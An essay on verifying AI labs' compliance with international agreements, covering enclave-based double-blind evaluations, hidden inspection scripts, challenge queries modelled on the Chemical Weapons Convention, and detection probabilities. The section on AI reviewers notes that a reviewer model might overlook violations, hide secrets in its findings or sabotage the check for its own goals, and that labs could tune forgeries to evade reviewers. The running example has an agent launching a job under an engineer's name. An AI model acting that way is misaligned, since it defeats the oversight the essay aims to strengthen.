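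*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a second pilot, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. It tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions. The evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had processed before. OpenMined reports that neither evaluator saw the model's weights and that Google saw neither the questions nor the model's responses.

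The technical report on this second pilot, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), also proposes a way to hide code. A secret program is made up of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out, and the other side reads the rest and decides whether to approve the code.

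The pilot did not fully achieve this. Some of Google's code used proprietary operations that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the list, and replacing them would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this, which was reasonable between partners, but a hostile inspector or host would probably have refused.

### Trusting the hardware

An enclave protects secrets only if its users can trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not to work together against them, according to a 2026 report by Trask and colleagues. The chip's protection depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds in and on keys that it uses to certify genuine chips. If either leaks, an impostor could pass as a genuine enclave. The lowest layers of software are not public, so nobody outside the manufacturer can fully check them.

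In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the attestation. An inspection of an AI lab could easily have the same structure, with the lab running the machine meant to hide the inspector's script from the lab itself. A US–China agreement would also face a problem with the chips, which in both pilots came from American designers (AMD, Intel and Nvidia). A Chinese lab or inspector would have to believe that the US government could not make those companies help it.

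Harack expects current enclaves to be good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. They were not built to withstand a great power, and Harack thinks it might be "foolhardy" to bet that they would survive a serious attack by the United States or China. The proposed alternative is a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The host would bring its data there, and the centre would check it against earlier commitments, run the tests and release only the results.

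Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. That estimate covers more than hidden queries.

Hiding a query makes the hardware problem harder. Cankaya's three-computer design guards against one rigged machine, but it does so by giving the program to the host's computer too. To keep the program secret, the parties would need a machine that the host can't read but still trusts with its records. A neutral site seems a better place for such a machine than the host's own building.

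### Keeping a hidden query honest

A host that can't read a script needs some other protection against espionage, but limits on output can't protect a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the lab uses method X.

The parties can limit what a hidden script can do. The Gemini pilot's list of permitted operations stops code from sending data out through unapproved channels, but an inspection script is supposed to return an answer, and it can test for method X using only harmless operations. Restricting what the script can read makes more sense in an inspection. The sealed environment could give it only agreed fields, such as job type, size, launcher, sign-off and login times, and withhold code and descriptions of methods. The inspector could also show that the hidden script belongs to the permitted class by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way of showing that a statement is true without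 revealing anything else.

The list of fields gives the host a hint about what to falsify. If it has 4 fields, the host knows nearly as much as if it had read the script. If it has 60, the host learns little, but the script could be used to steal more data. The parties would have to agree on a number in between, and the best fields to include are those the host can't easily falsify.

The inspector can also commit to the hidden script before the inspection. The sealed environment runs only a script that matches the commitment. After an agreed delay, the inspector reveals the script, and the host can see exactly what ran on its records. If the inspector refuses to reveal it, the agreement should treat that as a breach.

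This deters spying but doesn't prevent it, since the host may find out a year later that the inspector used a script to steal its method. Opening a script also uses it up, and may reveal an old suspicion or an informant. The parties can limit these losses by opening only some of the scripts. Suppose ten hidden scripts run each quarter and a joint random draw picks two to open, while the other eight stay secret and usable. If one of the ten is a spying tool every quarter, the host has a 20% chance of catching it each quarter and a 59% chance of catching at least one over a year.

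A trusted reviewer from a neutral country could read each script for signs of spying before it runs, sign the hash of every acceptable script, and keep the text confidential. The sealed environment would refuse unsigned scripts. Of these protections, only this one has someone read the whole script in advance, so it is the best defence against a subtle one-bit theft. But the reviewer would know the inspector's suspicions and a good deal about what the lab has to hide, so each side would have a reason to bribe or bug the reviewer. Even an honest reviewer is not a complete safeguard, since inspection equipment can conceal spying devices, such as the hidden antennas reportedly placed in UNSCOM's equipment.

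These protections can work together. A small output and a restricted set of fields limit the damage in advance, and the later opening gives the host evidence if the inspector and the reviewer both fail to protect it.

### AI reviewers with undisclosed instructions

The inspector could replace the fixed script with an AI reviewer, a model that reads the records under instructions the host hasn't seen. Scher's proposal for AI-assisted code review is an example if the instructions stay secret. A fixed script checks the same fields every time, but an AI reviewer could notice that a job is listed under an engineer's name although the transcript shows an agent chose the job, and then check the engineer's login times. The host would find it hard to predict which inconsistencies the reviewer will examine.

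The host has a right to know that the reviewer is the agreed one, which an attestation can help establish. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this idea to a public body that uses AI to assess funding applications. It points to a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy stating which versions of the model, software and standing instructions are approved. An inspector could publish a hash of the instructions instead of the text. This would address one of Scher's worries, that outsiders can't confirm the right review took place, but an attestation can't show that the reviewer's judgement was good.

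Errors add up quickly at this scale. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand and recognises 60% of real violations. In the running example, the reviewer would flag about 1,200 of the 2,000 hidden violations and about 200 innocent records. An honest lab would get only about 200 flags, so the inspector could easily tell the two labs apart. But if a lab had hidden only one violation, its flag, if there was one, would be lost among about 200 false alarms.

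The inspector can measure these error rates by adding canaries, such as 100 invented violations, to a copy of the records and counting how many the reviewer finds. The result will be too optimistic if the host's forgeries are better than the inspector's. A lab has its own capable models and can guess the likely instructions, so before committing to its records it could keep revising a forgery until none of the reviewers it tries flags it. Secret instructions give little protection against a false record that would convince any reader. Using several different models as reviewers, and not announcing which, would make the lab's tests less reliable.

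It also matters who built the reviewer. A model from the host's own lab might have been trained to overlook violations, and a model from a rival's lab might hide trade secrets in the wording of its findings. The model could also sabotage the check in pursuit of its own goals. The list of permitted operations doesn't prevent any of this, because every AI model runs on the same few kinds of arithmetic, and checking the operations doesn't show what a particular model is looking for.

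The parties can rely less on the reviewer's judgement if they treat its findings as leads. The reviewer would return only a job number and a reason from a fixed list, such as "launcher contradicts login record". A short script that both sides have read could then check whether the engineer named as the launcher was logged out when the job started. If the script confirms the contradiction, nobody has to trust the model that found it. This works only for violations that a simple check can confirm. Whether an engineer approved a job without really deciding on it would still be a matter of judgement.

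## Challenge queries on suspicion

A query pool covers only what the parties thought of when they agreed on it. Suppose an engineer leaves the lab and tells the inspector that agents started large training jobs under engineers' names on the night of 12 March. No script in the pool checks that night specifically. Readings from the inspector's own equipment may also conflict with the job log. Labs may also find a way to improve a model through activity that their logs record as ordinary use, and scripts written to find training jobs would miss it.

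A challenge query lets the inspector ask about such things, but only a few times a year, for a stated reason and with limits on the answer.

The closest model is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that member states have declared. The convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* also gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not the site was declared.

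### From a suspicion to an answer

The table adapts this procedure to records. Its rules and time limits are invented.

| Step | A possible rule | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three challenges a year | Harassing a rival |
| Statement of grounds | Name the rule, the records and the reason | Fishing for secrets |
| Freeze | The host preserves everything before it learns the grounds | Destroying evidence |
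| Objection | 24 hours, on agreed grounds only | Stalling |
| Ruling | A standing panel decides within 24 hours, or the query runs | A veto by the host |
| Query | At most ten job numbers leave the sealed environment | Espionage |
| Follow-up | The host has ten days to explain each one | Treating a mistake as a breach |

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no quota on challenge inspections. It requires states to avoid unfounded requests, and its Executive Council can consider making a state that abuses the right pay some or all of the inspection's cost. Challenge queries to AI labs probably need a quota as well as these safeguards, because a rival could benefit from the answers even when its suspicion is sincere. Challengers should not be charged for every query that finds no violation, since honest suspicions often turn out to be wrong.

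The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires a request to identify the provisions in doubt, describe the possible violation and give all appropriate information behind the concern. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, summarises a workshop of 28 experts and notes that the treaty sets no standard of evidence. A lab would want a stricter rule, such as one requiring a specific reason to expect the suspected breach in the records requested.

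Chemical inspectors have only a weak way to freeze the evidence. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before they enter the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. The host has to record the vehicles that leave, but inspectors can't search people or private cars leaving the site, so someone could carry data out on a memory stick. A lab that commits to its logs every night has already fixed most of the evidence. An order to freeze evidence then has to cover only the rest, such as chat messages, but it should cover all of the rest so that it doesn't reveal the target.

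Objections under the treaty mostly concern the boundary of the site. The host may propose a different boundary as long as it contains the whole area the challenger asked for. If the two sides can't agree within 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary stands. Tucker warns that a host can use a wider boundary to dilute the search. A lab could do the same by insisting that a question about one night cover the whole year. The agreement should therefore let the lab ask for a narrower output but not for a different set of records.

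The treaty makes a challenge hard to stop. The Executive Council has 12 hours to reject a request as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope, and rejection requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the challenger nor the host takes part, so in effect both count as votes to proceed. Scher suggests that international search warrants might instead each need approval from a judge appointed with the host country's consent. A judge can weigh confidential evidence, but a host could block every warrant by never agreeing on a judge. In a two-country agreement, the parties could appoint a panel before any dispute arises, with one member from each side and a neutral chair.

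### Managed access

Under managed access, the host may shield things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. It may also use random selective access, in which the inspectors see only a set number or percentage of the buildings but choose which ones.

A sealed environment gives a lab some of the same protection. For example, a script that returns only job numbers resembles a chemical test that reports only listed substances. But an AI agreement couldn't copy the whole list, because logging off the computers, which does little harm to an inspection of a chemical plant, would remove most of the evidence at an AI lab.

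Random selective access could work for code. Suppose a lab has 40 confidential code repositories and lets the inspector open four. If one of them contains the forbidden project, an inspector who chooses at random has a 10% chance of opening it. If the project is spread over eight repositories, the chance of opening at least one of them is about 61%. Instead of choosing all four at random, an inspector with a tip can include the suspect repository, and the host won't know which of the four prompted the challenge.

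The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host that withholds access to make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Similarly, a lab that won't let a script read a project's transcripts could let a neutral reviewer read them instead, or rerun the disputed job in the sealed environment.

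### Three challenges a year

Suppose the inspector submits the first challenge of the year on 1 April, about the night of 12 March. The script searches for large training jobs launched under the name of someone who was logged out at the time. The lab objects that the script would also read the transcripts of a confidential project. The panel bars the script from reading the transcripts but allows it to read the login records, and the script returns four job numbers.

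The lab shows that three of the engineers had logged in through a backup system, whose separate records the lab had also committed to. It can't explain the fourth job. The inspector asks for only that job's transcript, which shows that an agent launched the job and entered an engineer's name. In total, the lab has revealed four job numbers and one transcript.

The inspector makes two more challenges, in June and September, and neither finds a violation. That uses up the quota, so the host knows it won't face another challenge until January. Suppose the routine draws have a 15% chance of catching a given violation, and the possibility of a challenge adds a separate, independent 15% chance. Together they catch it about 28% of the time, just above the 25% needed to deter a host that gains 100 by cheating undetected and loses 300 if caught. After the September challenge, the chance of detection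 falls to 15%, and the host can expect to gain 40 by cheating.

Unlike inspectors of buildings, inspectors of records can examine past work if a new challenge may cover any record the host has committed to. A challenge in January could then examine October's jobs, so the host would only delay the inspection, although it would keep whatever it learned from the forbidden work. The parties could also restore a challenge that uncovers a violation, and allow a fourth if the whole panel agrees. Without such rules, the inspector will be reluctant to use the last challenge, and a host that expects this will act as if the quota were two instead of three.

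### Why nobody has held a challenge inspection

According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, even though some had accused others of violating it. By 2002, according to Tucker, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. Greengarden (2020) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested an inspection instead.

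States have several reasons to hold back from requesting challenge inspections. Greengarden mentions that the accused state may demand an inspection in return, that a request may expose intelligence, and that the accused can present a clean result as proof of innocence. A joint request would make each requesting state a less obvious target for retaliation. Many governments would also take offence at a challenge made without private talks first, according to Tucker, but talks give a violator time to remove the evidence. China, Iran and Russia have argued that such talks must come first, although the treaty only encourages them.

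Members have also had gentler ways to follow up suspicions, so the absence of challenge inspections doesn't mean that nobody did. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the OPCW has handled shortcomings through informal clarification and technical assistance. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and other countries.

The right to request a challenge inspection becomes harder to use the longer it goes unused. Tucker expected each year of disuse to make a first request more political and lead others to demand more proof. Practical preparations are also incomplete. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not supplied radio frequency information for them. An unused right may still deter some violations, but it did not stop Syria from using chlorine after joining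 in 2013.

The experts at Tucker's workshop thought that one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy for the treaty. An AI agreement could set the expectation of regular challenges from the start, so that each one would be less of an accusation. It could also require private talks before a challenge with little risk, because the talks wouldn't give a host that has already committed to its records a chance to change them.

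### Triggers that need no accuser

Another way to avoid accusations is to let a measurement trigger the challenge. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose this for a future AI treaty in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), which came out of a two-day research event where they studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. They argue that states don't invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. They don't list the cases behind this claim, but Syria, which Russia shielded in the UN Security Council, fits it.

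Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a system that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors would visit sites routinely, at a state's request, or after an anomaly. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. They leave calibrating the triggers to later work.

Calibration will be difficult. A system that checks each of 50 data centres daily and wrongly raises an alarm in one check out of a thousand would produce about 18 false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore probably lead to a request for an explanation before a query, and shouldn't count against anyone's quota.

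A published trigger also gives the host a threshold to stay under, as the auditors' limit did for HealthSouth's staff. Varying the threshold at random would make it riskier for the host to try this. Automatic triggers can't respond to a tip from an engineer, so they would have to supplement challenges by states or inspectors rather than replace them.

### Chosen and random checks in Gujarat

An inspector with limited time has to divide it between following up suspicions and making random checks. The best evidence on this choice comes from *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), which reports a field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants increased their compliance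 only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose, which probably explains the small effect.

The researchers then used the experiment to model the regulator's choices. The regulator visits half of the plants less than once a year, but may visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times a year. In simulations, the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

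This is a strong argument for letting inspectors follow their suspicions, but the result may not fully apply to AI labs. The threefold difference comes from a model and measures pollution, not the number of violations found. A lab that learns what makes inspectors suspicious can also move its violations elsewhere, which is probably harder for a polluting factory.

The table applies the threefold difference to a job log for illustration. Suppose that 200 of the 200,000 records (0.1%) hide a violation, and that the rate is 0.3% among records that look suspicious. The inspector has time to review 300 records and recognises every violation among them.

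| How the inspector divides 300 reviews | Chance of finding a violation if suspicions are good | Chance if the host has learned to avoid suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 26% | 26% |
| 100 random, 200 suspicious | 50% | 10% |
| All suspicious | 59% | 0% |

Mixing random reviews with reviews of suspicious records lowers the chance of detection when the inspector's suspicions are right, but preserves some when they are wrong. The random reviews also show whether the suspicions are useful. If the suspicious records are no worse than the random ones, the inspector should look for different signs.

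A specific tip can raise the chance of finding a violation by much more than a factor of three. If half of all such tips are right, a single challenge query may have close to an even chance of finding a violation, about twice the chance from 300 random reviews. It therefore seems sensible to save challenges for specific tips and anomalies, and to use random draws at published odds for general monitoring.

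### Reading a refusal

A refusal is evidence of cheating, but its strength depends on how often honest hosts refuse. Suppose that 10% of labs are cheating, and that 80% of cheating labs and 20% of honest ones would refuse a certain query. After a refusal, the chance that the lab is cheating rises from 10% to about 31%, so most labs that refuse are still honest.

The duty to offer other proof makes refusals much more informative. Suppose that 90% of the honest labs that refuse can offer a satisfactory alternative, compared with 20% of the cheating ones. If a lab refuses and offers nothing satisfactory, the chance that it is cheating is 78%. If it offers a satisfactory alternative, the chance falls to 9%, slightly below its starting value.

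Trial inspections at British government sites suggest that a complete refusal is hard to justify. According to Tucker, the main lesson for hosts was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. A host's manner is weaker evidence than a refusal, since inspectors in the same trials became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the final report to assess how much access and cooperation the host gave. The challenging state may propose an observer, and the host may turn the observer away, but the report must record that too. An AI agreement should go further and set a penalty for unexplained refusals. If that penalty is lighter than the one for a proven violation, a cheating host will always refuse, so the two should be about equal once the deadline for other proof has passed.

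### When the suspicion is wrong

Even challenges based on good tips often find no violation. If one tip in five is right, and the query always exposes a real violation, all three of a year's challenges will come back clean about half the time. The parties should expect this and not treat a clean result as abuse, since the challenger has already used up one of its limited challenges.

A clean result doesn't prove innocence, since the script may have looked in the wrong place. Greengarden points out that members of the chemical weapons treaty may request another inspection of the same state. For AI labs, it would be reasonable to require new evidence for a second challenge on the same matter. Otherwise, a rival could base repeated challenges on one rumour and learn a little more each time.

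### Protecting the source

The best challenges may depend on people like the engineer in the example. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects and suggests rewarding them, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a script about the night of 12 March could expose the engineer as the source.

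A script that runs the same test on all 90 nights of the quarter would still find the jobs without revealing which night prompted the query. The limit of ten job numbers matters more for a script this broad.

Public evidence can sometimes replace the tip in the statement of grounds. Krawec describes a database in which the IAEA collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activities. Software adds new items twice a day, and analysts check them by hand. An AI inspectorate with a similar database could look for job advertisements or chip purchases that support the tip. The public evidence would have to justify the challenge by itself, or the panel would be ruling on a pretext.

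If there is no such evidence, the challenger has to tell someone what it knows. Tucker warns that information given to the OPCW's Executive Council usually reaches member governments and is likely to leak. The experts at the workshop therefore expected a challenger to keep its formal request vague and give the inspectors the details in private. In an AI agreement, the neutral chair of the panel could hear the full evidence alone, but the host would then have to accept a ruling without seeing the reasons for it.

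The inspector can also wait to issue the challenge, because the lab can no longer change the records. A challenge in September reveals less about who talked in April, but it gives the lab five more months to continue the forbidden work.
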